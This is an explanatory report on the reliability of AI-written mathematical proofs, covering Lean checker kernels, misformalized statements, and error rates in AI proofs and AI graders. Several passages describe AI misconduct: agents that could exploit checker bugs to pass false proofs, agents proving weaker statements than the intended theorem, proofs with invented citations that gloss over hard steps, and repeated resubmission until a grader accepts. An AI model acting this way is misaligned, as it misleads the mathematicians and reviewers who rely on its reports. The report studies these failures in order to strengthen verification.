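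If the two checkers' faults are independent, someone submitting flawed proofs at random would need about a million attempts to get one past both. An author who wants a false proof accepted can do much better by studying the checkers separately. At the same invented rates, finding a fault takes about 1,000 attempts per checker. If a single proof can exploit both faults, as the Collatz proof did, the author needs only about 2,000 attempts, twice as many as for one checker.

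Against such an author, whether each checker has a fault that the author can find matters far more than how often random mistakes slip through. Suppose each checker has a 20% chance of having such a fault, and the author can always combine faults in one proof. If the two checkers are independent, the chance that both have a fault, and so that the author succeeds, is 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they share code that has a 10% chance of containing a fault, and the rest of each checker's 20% risk is independent, the author's chance rises to about 11%.

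| Checkers | Accidentally flawed proofs that pass | Chance that a determined author succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 20% |
| Two with independent faults | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4% |
| Two with shared code | About 1 in 2,000 | About 11% |

An outdated second checker may add almost no protection against a determined author. If it has a publicly known fault, the author only needs to find a fault in the main kernel, and the chance of success rises back to 20%.

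Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. This is reassuring about proofs written so far, although he would not know about an exploit that nobody noticed. The advice in Lean's manual to treat unreviewed AI proofs as malicious is still sensible, because the same models can find kernel bugs when people ask them to, and an extra check usually takes little computation for a proof of ordinary size.

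### Kernels that come with proofs

A second checker can catch a bug in the first only if it doesn't have a matching bug. Another approach is to prove that a checker never accepts a false theorem. Paulson describes Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, as the ultimate choice for people who care most about soundness. Lean's equivalent, lean4lean, was unfinished in July, and Breitner decided not to wait for it.

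Breitner began on July 30 by asking Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in set theory. Whenever the checker simplified an expression, for example, it would also have to prove that the old and new expressions stood for the same set. This would have shown that each proof it accepted was sound, but not that the program was free of bugs. After a few weeks the modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it.

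Its successor, con-leche, is the kernel that Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. The proof covers the whole program. It shows that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory, meaning a way of interpreting everything in the collection as sets. Each type becomes a set, and each term becomes a member of its type's set. A contradiction becomes the empty set. A proof of it would have to be a member of that set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept one.

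The theorem about con-leche rules out programming mistakes like those found in the official kernel, where a missing check let it accept a proof of a contradiction. It doesn't guarantee that con-leche accepts good proofs, since a program that rejected everything would also satisfy it. The evidence that con-leche does accept them is practical. De Moura reports that it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

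The proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Con-leche follows Carneiro's model, which uses ZFC, the standard set theory, with additional, extremely large sets called inaccessible cardinals. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Marcello Mamino (2026) prove that any statement of second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, is provable in Lean exactly when it is provable in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. So anyone who accepts that set theory has no further reason to doubt what Lean's logic proves about such statements.

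It is easy to make mistakes in proofs about type theory, and one of Carneiro's own proofs contained one. He had published a proof that any two types of the same Lean term must be equal, but in his lean4lean paper he reports an error in one of its technical lemmas and lists the result as a conjecture. The error doesn't affect his argument that Lean is consistent, because the model can be built without that result, but he needed some form of it to prove lean4lean correct. In October, de Moura expected the verification of lean4lean to be complete within a few months, which would give Lean three verified kernels.

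### Faults outside the kernel

The theorem about con-leche doesn't cover Lean's compiler or its runtime (the supporting code that every Lean program relies on). A September incident shows that faults there are a realistic concern. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, presents a short, nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked with its usual ticks. The proof exploited a fault in a low-level function that extracts part of a text string. The company's researchers found the fault while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, and they stress that it was not a kernel bug.

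Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust to guard against faults in Lean's compiler and runtime. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so con-ron should reject a bad proof that con-leche accepts because of such a fault. Using both checkers gives little extra protection against a mistake in the algorithm, because they share it. People have to rely on the consistency proof or on a checker with a different design to guard against such mistakes.

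Lean 4.35.0, released in October, includes nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron alongside the official kernel. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs them all on a project inside a sandbox. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops with an error if its memory becomes corrupted, because otherwise the corruption might silently change the result. De Moura has asked users to tell the Lean FRO if the kernels give different results on a proof.

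The five kernels represent at most three separate designs, though, because Lean4lean follows the official kernel and con-ron follows con-leche. Nanoda and con-ron are both written in Rust, so a fault in the Rust compiler could affect both. The verified kernels will also need continuing work. Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the official kernel, and each time its rules change, Breitner has to update con-leche and repair the consistency proof. De Moura warns that the current way of running external checkers can't handle the largest new libraries.

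When Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, con-leche was one of the checkers the Lean community used on it. Claude had written both the proof and con-leche, but people can check con-leche's consistency proof with the official kernel and with nanoda, neither of which Claude wrote, so they don't have to take Claude's word for the checker.

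## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A proof can pass all five kernels that ship with Lean and still prove the wrong theorem. The intended statement is in a paper or in somebody's head, so a kernel cannot compare the formal statement with it. A formal statement that does not mean what was intended is called a *misformalization*, and no kernel can detect one.

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena Project, gives an example like this:

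```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The symbol `∀` means "for all", and `ℕ` is another name for `Nat`. So the statement means that for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. Many books would state Fermat's Last Theorem in much the same words, because they start the natural numbers at 1. Lean starts them at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false, even though it compiles. The author has to add that x, y and z are greater than zero.

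Anyone who tried to prove the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem would fail and might then notice the mistake. But an AI system allowed to prove or disprove it could disprove it in one line, and a careless user might announce that the theorem itself had been disproved in Lean.

Mistakes that make a statement trivially true are more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. Here is one:

```
theorem below_one : ∃ n : ℕ, ((n : ℚ) + 1) / n < 1 :=
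  ⟨0, by norm_num⟩
```

This theorem states that for some natural number n, (n + 1)/n is less than 1. (The `ℚ` makes Lean calculate with fractions.) In ordinary mathematics that is false, since n + 1 is always larger than n. But a function in Lean has to return a value for every input, and by convention division by zero returns 0. The proof uses n = 0, which gives 1/0 = 0, and 0 is less than 1. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists similar conventions, such as 2 − 3 being 0 for natural numbers and the square root of −1 being 0. These conventions can mislead someone who reads the symbols in the usual way, though they don't make Lean's logic inconsistent.

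Contradictory hypotheses have the same effect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a combinatorics problem about the shortest period of a sequence. The Lean version assumed that the sequence had no period smaller than N. Every sequence repeats after a shift of zero places, so no sequence could meet the assumption, and any conclusion followed from it.

### Kinds of mistake

*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes the open-source project that supplied AlphaProof Nexus with its Erdős problems. The project now holds 7,559 Lean statements, and the paper classifies 291 misformalizations that contributors have fixed. In 252 of these (87%), the source was clear but the translation was wrong. Another 23 arose because the source left a convention unstated, and in the other 16 the source itself was wrong.

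Some translators choose the wrong domain, as in Buzzard's example. Even the value of 1/2 × 2 depends on the domain. It is 1 for fractions but 0 for natural numbers, because Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0 when dividing natural numbers.

A formal statement may also leave out a hypothesis, sometimes because the original author did. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, found seven published papers whose main theorem was false as printed, nearly always for a trivial reason. One theorem gives an upper bound that includes the logarithm of a certain size. If that size is 1, the logarithm and the bound are both 0, but the quantity being bounded is positive. Experts would supply the missing condition without thinking about it.

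Judging whether an omission matters can take some mathematics. The Lean version of a linear algebra exercise omits the textbook's condition that a space is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize the omission, saying the theorem needs the condition. But the theorem also holds for infinite-dimensional spaces, given the axiom of choice, which Lean has, so the Lean version is just more general than the textbook's.

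An early Lean version of Erdős Problem 274 contained two further kinds of mistake. The problem is whether some group can be divided exactly into two or more cosets (shifted copies of subgroups) of different sizes. The Lean version put "for every group" outside the question, so a single yes or no had to be right for all groups. It also used a library definition under which subgroups cover a group if they *generate* it. The even numbers and the multiples of 3 together generate all the integers, since 3 − 2 = 1, but they don't cover the integers, because 1 is in neither set.

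Lean does not check whether a theorem's name matches its statement, so a theorem can have the right name and a statement that is too weak. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026), AI agents translated a textbook that includes a theorem about square matrices of any size. The agents instead proved seven separate theorems, for sizes 1 to 7. In a more extreme case, readers in the forum thread *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Logan, 2025) found that the entire statement of a theorem named `zeta_resonator_proves_RH` was `True`.

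### How often statements are wrong

Several groups have audited collections of formal statements. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked 488 contest problems by hand. Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026), in *FormalScience*, had a language model judge 200 physics problems that AI models had formalized under a physicist's supervision. The table lists their results with those of the groups already mentioned.

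| Statements | Written by | Unfaithful | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, 488 contest problems | People | More than half, counting simplifications | People |
| ProofNet, 371 undergraduate exercises | People | At least 1% | A program that looks for counterexamples |
| Formal Conjectures, 100 statements | People, some with AI help | At least 14% | People and AI models |
| *Annals of Mathematics*, 50 theorems | Specialists | 22% | AI models, then people |
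| Numerical analysis textbook, 95 statements | AI agents | 42% | An AI model |
| Combinatorics textbook, 1,438 statements | AI agents | 18% | An AI model |
| Physics, 200 problems | AI models and a physicist | 28% | An AI model |

These rates measure different things. The miniF2F figure includes many statements that were easier than the original problem, and only 16 that were impossible to prove. The ProofNet figure covers only faults that a program could demonstrate, so the true rate is almost certainly higher. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran such programs on 13 versions of five collections and got 4,833 warnings. They could prove 398 of these, half of which were axioms in a single collection.

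The *Annals* result is the most sobering because the people involved were so well qualified. Browning and colleagues, including Buzzard, spent ten months writing 50 statements by hand, and reviewed each in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors, and the models found mistakes in 11 of them. The team fixed all the mistakes before publication, and by October nobody had found another.

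Figures that rest on an AI judge are less certain. Meek and colleagues rechecked 20 of the judge's verdicts on the numerical analysis book and agreed with all ten passes but only eight of the ten failures, so the book's true failure rate may be nearer a third than 42%. The judge that Meadows and colleagues used may have been too lenient. It rated 92% of a sample from miniF2F as preserving the logic of the original, though Ospanov and colleagues found discrepancies in more than half of that collection. Judges also differ greatly. On one set of physics translations by GPT-5.1, the main judge passed 76.5% on this measure and a second judge passed 28%.

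Faulty statements can make AI provers look much better than they are. Ospanov and colleagues paired one model that translated contest problems into Lean with another that proved the translated statements. On half of miniF2F, Lean accepted a proof from the best pair for 77.5% of the problems. The figure fell to 49.2% when the researchers gave no credit for proofs where the translation had greatly simplified the problem.

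### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38, or 13%, whose code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality. The headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers that an impressive result in itself, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily credit the check to the full conjecture. (Even when the statements match, the formal proof may differ from the paper's.)

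A Lean expert can usually spot this kind of mismatch by reading a few lines. That is not possible for the Hodge conjecture, whose Lean statement needs more than 10,000 lines of supporting code.

In October the AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom's *Notes from the frontier* (2026) describes as the longest proof in the history of mathematics. The theorem says that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the *sporadic groups*. Stating it in Lean requires defining every family and every exception. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from the Tau Ceti library, but most of them don't affect its meaning. Buzzard estimates that the definitions that do affect it take up around 5,600 lines.

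AI systems both write and review that library's code, according to *TauCeti*, its page on Lean's package index. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

### Ways to check a statement

The basic remedy is to read the statement and every definition it depends on. The *Annals* project shows that even specialists miss things, and few people will read 5,600 lines with full attention. AI models can help. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems whose faults they already knew. It caught 91% of them, but only about a quarter of its warnings were correct, so a person still had to sort through them. Encouragingly, the newer models that Browning and colleagues used found real errors that careful reviewers had missed.

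People can also write the formal statement before anyone has a proof, when they don't yet know how the proof will go and so can't adjust the statement to fit it. In a 2024 discussion of the simple groups theorem, Johan Commelin argued that people should write the statement themselves, even if AI systems end up writing the proofs. Firsching and colleagues report that proofs written for statements already in their collection confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem. OpenAI also used the collection's Navier–Stokes statement, with only superficial changes.

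Comparator can then enforce the trusted statement, but it can't check whether the statement is right. A theorem that nobody had thought of before the AI system proved it has no trusted statement. Many theorems are also hard for people to state in Lean. Browning and colleagues graded 207 recent *Annals* papers by how hard it would be to state their main results. They judged that Mathlib already had all the definitions needed for 40 of the papers, and that 30 would need a major research project.

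A third approach is to test new definitions by proving simple, well-known facts. More than a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures serve this purpose. One definition there was supposed to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it also required the infinitely many zeros above the highest power to be odd, so no polynomial qualified. Trying to prove that x + 1 qualifies would have exposed the error.

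Tests can also miss the faulty case. Another definition concerned groups with *polynomial growth*, where the number of elements that can be written as a product of at most n generators is at most a constant times a fixed power of n. The definition required this bound at n = 0 as well, where the number of elements is 1 but any positive power of n is 0. The integers, the standard example, failed because they need a positive power. Finite groups still passed because they need only the zeroth power, which is taken to be 1 even at n = 0, so a tester who tried only finite groups would have approved the definition.

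Two people, or two AI systems, can also formalize the same statement separately and then try to prove that each version implies the other. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) used this method in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* to test whether rewording a theorem changes its translation. Between 19% and 56% of the pairs counted as equivalent, depending on the model and the problem set. Most of the others failed because at least one version didn't compile. When both compiled, they usually agreed. But if a model makes the same mistake twice, its two versions will also agree, so the versions should come from different sources.

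Such a test can miss a real equivalence because the prover doesn't find the proof. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, one version was that a set is infinite and the other that each natural number can be matched to a different element of it. These are equivalent, but the automatic search failed to prove it. The test can also pass versions that differ in meaning. Any two proved statements imply each other, so once both versions have been proved, a proof of equivalence is worthless unless it avoids using those proofs. Comparing definitions is safer, for instance by proving that two definitions of a simple group pick out exactly the same groups.

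The last remedy is to translate the Lean statement back into prose and compare the result with the original. This suits people who can't read Lean, but they have to trust the translator. Ospanov and colleagues tested such an automated judge on one model's translations of contest problems into Lean. The judge passed 97.5% of them, while human reviewers passed 62.7%. Meek and colleagues used a more careful setup, in which the translator saw only the Lean code and a model from a different family made the comparison. On 73% to 78% of statements, that model reached the same verdict as a judge that read the Lean directly.

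An accurate translation of a formal statement into English can still hide a mistake. Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem translates to a claim about "all natural numbers x, y and z", and a reader who takes the natural numbers to start at 1 won't notice that the formal version also allows 0.

### Whether a proof is evidence for its statement

Buzzard calls the proof itself "by far the strongest evidence" that the simple groups statement is right. If one of the sporadic groups were defined incorrectly, the real group would be a finite simple group missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and a working kernel would reject every attempt to prove it. A successful proof therefore rules out all such omissions, which nobody could guarantee by reading 5,600 lines.

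A machine-checked proof doesn't rule out mistakes in the definitions that make the theorem weaker. If one of the infinite families were defined so loosely that it included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivially true. The natural defence is to prove more about the definitions. Carneiro recalls that people once suggested defining a sporadic group as the simple group with a certain number of elements, which he found technically true but unhelpful. The number of elements would make a good test, though. No other finite simple group has the same number of elements as a sporadic group, so a proof that each of the 26 definitions gives a simple group of the right size would show that they are correct. Similar proofs about the infinite families would help to expose loose definitions.

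The audit of 100 statements from Formal Conjectures found 14 that were unfaithful. Four were unprovable, seven were at least as hard as the originals, and three were weaker. A proof would rule out only the four unprovable ones. Proved statements could even be unfaithful more often than the full set, because provers succeed more often on weak statements. Suppose a prover can solve all three weak statements but only one in 20 of the other 93 provable ones. It will produce about eight proofs, three of them for statements weaker than intended.

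The length of a proof is also evidence of whether the formal statement says what was meant. If the statement were true for a silly reason, an AI prover would probably find a short proof, since nothing makes it avoid shortcuts. A proof that has to work through most of the known argument is therefore much better evidence than a one-page proof. This supports Buzzard's remark about the simple groups, although defining one family too loosely might remove only part of the work. The comparison can't be made for the Hodge conjecture, which nobody has proved.

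An unexpectedly easy proof is a reason to reread the statement. In late 2025 the automated prover Aristotle settled Erdős Problem 124. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the formal statement a misformalization that went unnoticed until the system found a trivial proof. Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue of Erdős problems, wrote that the proof correctly solved a problem Erdős had posed in at least one source. Both can be right if Erdős posed the problem in more than one form, and only someone who reads his papers can say which form he cared about.

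## How often errors survive in natural-language proofs

A theorem stated in prose needs no translation into Lean, but readers have to find any errors in the proof themselves. Researchers now have reasonable figures for how often AI systems write wrong proofs, but they know much less about how often graders accept the wrong ones.

### From contest problems to research problems

In March 2025, AI models could rarely prove a hard contest problem. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 of the best reasoning models on the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and human experts marked each proof out of seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the available points, and the other models earned less than 5% each. When the researchers tried using language models as graders, the models awarded points for wrong or unjustified reasoning and inflated scores by a factor of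 up to 20.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (June 2025) collected more than 5,000 AI-written proofs that people had judged, including answers to olympiad problems. The researchers used these judgments to train a small model (8 billion parameters) to grade proofs. It did so as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and nearly as well as GPT-5, the best grader in the study.

Models have improved greatly since then. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of five models on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems came out after the models' training data ended. A proof earned seven points if it was complete and none if it lacked an essential step. A different frontier model audited each proof, and three past medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems with each of the two agent programs that ran it. The weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs.

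### First Proof

Research problems are a harder test. Mathematicians have solved the First Proof problems but have not published their solutions, so AI systems can't look them up.

The first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading. OpenAI estimated that its model had solved at least five of the ten problems. Scientific American reported that experts began questioning some credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the answers came out. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to check.

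*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four AI systems on ten new problems. The test produced 39 proofs, one fewer than planned because of a technical failure. Two or three of the 30 expert referees read each proof without knowing which system had written it. They rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. A proof with a real mathematical error could still get "minor revisions" if the referee was sure that a competent mathematician could fix the error unsupervised. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof got one of the top two ratings.

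In October, First Proof (2026) tested five systems on a third batch of ten problems. Wrong proofs could now get negative marks, to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores of all five. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a proof counted as correct at 0.5 or above. The models come from First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

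| System | Main models | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

*From Solvers to Research* points out that a "correct" proof could contain small errors that were easy to fix, so even these scores are slightly generous. Siege declined to answer five problems, but only three of the five proofs it submitted were correct. Declining problems didn't make its other proofs especially reliable, though five proofs are too few to judge by. If the other systems answered every problem, 22 of the 45 proofs were not rated correct.

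GPT-6 Astra gave seven correct answers, two more than OpenAI's earlier model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, gave in the second batch. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had instructions not to return until it had a complete proof, but the referees accepted only five of the ten proofs it submitted.

### What the errors look like

The second-batch referees often found that AI systems had covered the routine parts of an argument in great detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Some proofs said that a key claim followed from "standard arguments" without giving any. This pattern makes spot checks unreliable. If one step of a 200-step proof is wrong, a reader who checks 20 steps at random has only a 10% chance of finding it, and the other steps may look convincing.

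The referees flagged 12 of the 39 proofs for a citation that was wrong or invented, or that didn't support the claim. Six of the 12 came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, whose instructions required a proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement. This may have led it to cite something when it had no proof.

Some bad citations did little harm, but others hid the whole difficulty of the problem. Problem 2 concerned the shape of Möbius bands, which are made by giving a strip a half-twist and joining its ends. One system relied on a published theorem by Richard Schwartz, who had also written the problem. The theorem covers only strips that bend without stretching or shrinking, but the problem allowed the strip to stretch in some directions and shrink in others. Assuming that the theorem still applied amounted to assuming the answer.

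In Problem 3, one proof depended on a lemma that the referees showed to be false by constructing a counterexample. The proof presented this lemma and another as consequences of published work, but neither seems to appear in the cited sources. All three referees rejected the proof. In Problem 1, one system tried to prove that no structure of a certain kind exists, but one does.

A specialist may notice that a hard step is suspiciously short or that a citation looks odd. Sign errors and missing cases are harder to spot because the proof still looks complete.

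### The three papers OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI withdrew three papers from its October release because of a sign error of this kind. None of the three had Lean code. The company withdrew them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

The three withdrawn papers are 0.4% of the 722 released, or about 0.8% of the roughly 400 without Lean code. Neither figure is an error rate for the release, because nobody could have read hundreds of research papers carefully in a day, and people presumably looked first at the ones about famous problems. The three withdrawals also came from a single mistake, so they could be counted as one error or three.

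Counting only withdrawals also misses errors that the company could repair. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that 14 other papers had needed repairs, which they consider normal for frontier research. Including those raises the total to 17 papers, or 2.4%, but that still counts only the problems people had found in four days.

Expert review of a random sample would give a much better estimate of the error rate. OpenAI could also publish how many proofs needed repair while it was formalizing them. That figure might understate the error rate in the rest of the release, because correct proofs are easier to formalize than wrong ones.

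### Errors in published human proofs

The error rate in human papers would be a useful comparison for these figures, but retractions are a poor way to estimate it. Journals retract papers for plagiarism and fraud as well as mistakes, and a mathematician who finds a gap in a published proof may issue a correction, publish a new proof or just tell colleagues.

Formalization provides better evidence, though so far mostly from individual cases. Browning and colleagues found false main theorems in seven *Annals of Mathematics* papers, about 3% of the 207 they assessed. But they formalized only 50 statements, and people can easily overlook a missing condition until they try to state a theorem precisely, so the true share may be higher. The mistakes suggest that referees at a leading journal often miss small omissions, but don't show how often the proofs themselves fail.

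Formalizing a proof can expose deeper problems. While formalizing a 2013 paper by Vladimir Shchur in Isabelle, Sébastien Gouëzel found a gap in its main argument. The theorem was true, and Gouëzel and Shchur later published a corrected proof. In 2023 Terence Tao formalized a recent paper of his own in Lean and found that one of its bounds failed in a small case, an error he could fix.

False results can survive for much longer. Around 1990, the mathematicians Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem about spaces and higher-dimensional algebra, with a mistake in the proof that they and their referees had missed. Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample in 1998, but he didn't identify the faulty step, and Voevodsky didn't accept that the theorem was false until 2013.

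### How well human graders agree

The studies above treat expert verdicts as the truth, so it matters how often experts agree. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems, several people independently graded answers to 43 questions. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to contest problems from the 2025 USAMO and planted errors that should lower the score by a chosen number of points. Two people marked the 48 resulting solutions. The researchers also had an AI system plant errors in the same way, and two experts marked 50 of the results.

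| Proofs | Scale | Same score | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IMProofBench*, 43 questions | 0–3 | 56.2% | 89.6% |
| USAMO, errors planted by people, 48 solutions | 0–7 | 58% | 85% |
| Contest problems, errors planted by AI, 50 solutions | 0–7 | 51% | 100% |

The scale affects how impressive these figures are. Two people scoring at random would be within one point of each other 63% of the time on a scale of 0 to 3, but only 34% on a scale of 0 to 7.

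People may score a proof differently and still agree about the mathematics. One second-batch referee called a solution to Problem 1 essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions, but both thought the argument was correct. Ospanov and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 90.4% for contests where graders only judge whether a proof is right or wrong.

Two graders would agree on about 90% of proofs if each were wrong about 5% of the time and their mistakes were independent. But agreement can't reveal mistakes that both graders make. If each were wrong about 10% of the time and half of those mistakes were the same, they would also agree on about 90% of proofs. So the people whose verdicts set the standard for AI graders could be wrong twice as often as the agreement rate suggests.

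### How well AI graders do

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) includes a test in which models grade proofs given only the problem and the proof. A version of Gemini Deep Think that had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad matched the human grade only 50.2% of the time. This figure doesn't give its false acceptance rate, because a mismatched grade can be too strict or too lenient.

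The same paper describes an automatic grader, ProofAutoGrader, whose scores followed human scores much more closely. The grader was given a correct solution and marking guidelines, and the researchers compared total scores over 30 problems, so mistakes on individual proofs partly cancelled out. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) also found that automatic and blind expert scores were highly consistent on a set of 30 hard problems. These results are good reasons to use AI graders to compare models, but weaker reasons to believe a grader's verdict on one proof of an open problem, where nobody has a correct solution and mistakes can't cancel out across problems.

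Newer AI graders still don't match human experts. Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models on their 48 USAMO solutions, and none agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. The researchers then had a model defend every grade from 0 to 7 and repeatedly judge how fair its defences were, spending more time on the grades still in contention. This method scored 26.4% higher than an earlier grading system on a standard measure of agreement, without any retraining.

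The available tests on research proofs are small. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned some of First Proof's second-batch proofs into a test for AI graders. The test contains 16 proofs, 13 flawed and three correct, with 24 known errors. The researchers let the graders search the web but blocked First Proof's site, which has the referees' reports. Even if a grader rejected all 13 flawed proofs, it could plausibly still accept as many as 20% of flawed proofs in general.

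Many developers now use AI graders to measure progress, which makes the graders' mistakes harder to see. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), for example, scores proofs of 245 undergraduate and graduate problems with a grader trained on expert annotations. Suppose such a grader passes 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. A model that solves 20% of the problems would then score 26%, with 18 percentage points from correct proofs and 8 from wrong ones.

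### When two AI checks make the same mistake

In July 2026, an AI system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models officially competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that the system submitted proofs of all six problems, and that a panel of AI graders had passed each one. Official human graders gave four of the proofs full marks, but gave the other two, for Problems 3 and 6, only one point out of seven each. The total of 30 points was enough for a gold medal, which required 29.

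Two of the six proofs that the panel had accepted were badly incomplete or wrong. A separate jury of models had also missed the errors and given both proofs credit. After the deadline, the system found another proof of Problem 6, and a human grader unofficially gave it four points.

Two AI graders may make the same mistake because they learned from similar material, or because the second has read the first one's report. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* describes grading prompts with and without earlier AI reviews, and the version with reviews warned the grader that those reviews might be wrong. A warning may help, but only a grader that hasn't seen the reviews can judge the proof without their influence.

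### How likely an accepted proof is to be right

Combining these results gives an estimate of how far to trust an accepted proof. Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts are correct, and that a grader passes 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the grader passes 90 of the 100 correct proofs and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. Half of the accepted proofs are therefore wrong, even though the grader judges 90% of proofs correctly.

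The general formula is

> share of accepted proofs that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of attempts that are correct, a is the share of correct proofs that the grader passes, and f is its false acceptance rate.

The table shows the effect of adding a second grader with the same rates, if a proof has to pass both.

| Checks on 1,000 attempts | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are wrong |
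|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Two graders, independent mistakes | 81 | 9 | 10% |
| Two graders, second passes half the wrong proofs that the first passed | 81 | 45 | 36% |
| Two graders, identical mistakes | 90 | 90 | 50% |

An accepted proof is also more likely to be correct when the prover is better. If 70% of attempts are correct, as with GPT-6 Astra in the third batch, only about 5% of the proofs accepted by a single grader with the same rates are wrong. But this assumes that the grader catches a strong model's mistakes as easily as a weak model's, and a stronger model's mistakes may be subtler.

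Repeated attempts can make a grader much more likely to accept a wrong proof. Suppose a model can't solve a problem but keeps writing new proofs until the grader accepts one. If each wrong proof has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is about 88%. How far to trust an accepted proof therefore depends partly on how many attempts the grader rejected before it.

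If only 10% of attempted proofs are correct and a grader accepts 90% of those, it needs a false acceptance rate of about 0.1% for 99% of the proofs it accepts to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is that low, the grader would have to reject about 3,000 wrong proofs without a mistake, but the First Proof test for AI graders has only 13 wrong proofs.

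## What a checked theorem says about the written argument

Many AI-written papers now come with a formal proof of the same theorem. If a kernel accepts that proof and the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, the theorem is true. But the kernel doesn't check the paper's written argument, which may still be wrong. Three results from late 2026 came with very different amounts of prose, and a reader can learn different things from each.

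| Result | Released | Prose | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of Navier–Stokes flows (OpenAI) | September 8 | A 166-page paper | About 423,500 lines of Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, with Claude) | November 20 | A four-page announcement | About 17 million lines of Lean |
| Invariant subspace problem (Claude) | December 2 | A five-page paper | A formal version |

### A paper and a Lean proof of the same result

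The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's timeline, in which AI agents found the argument and GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified it in 17 hours.

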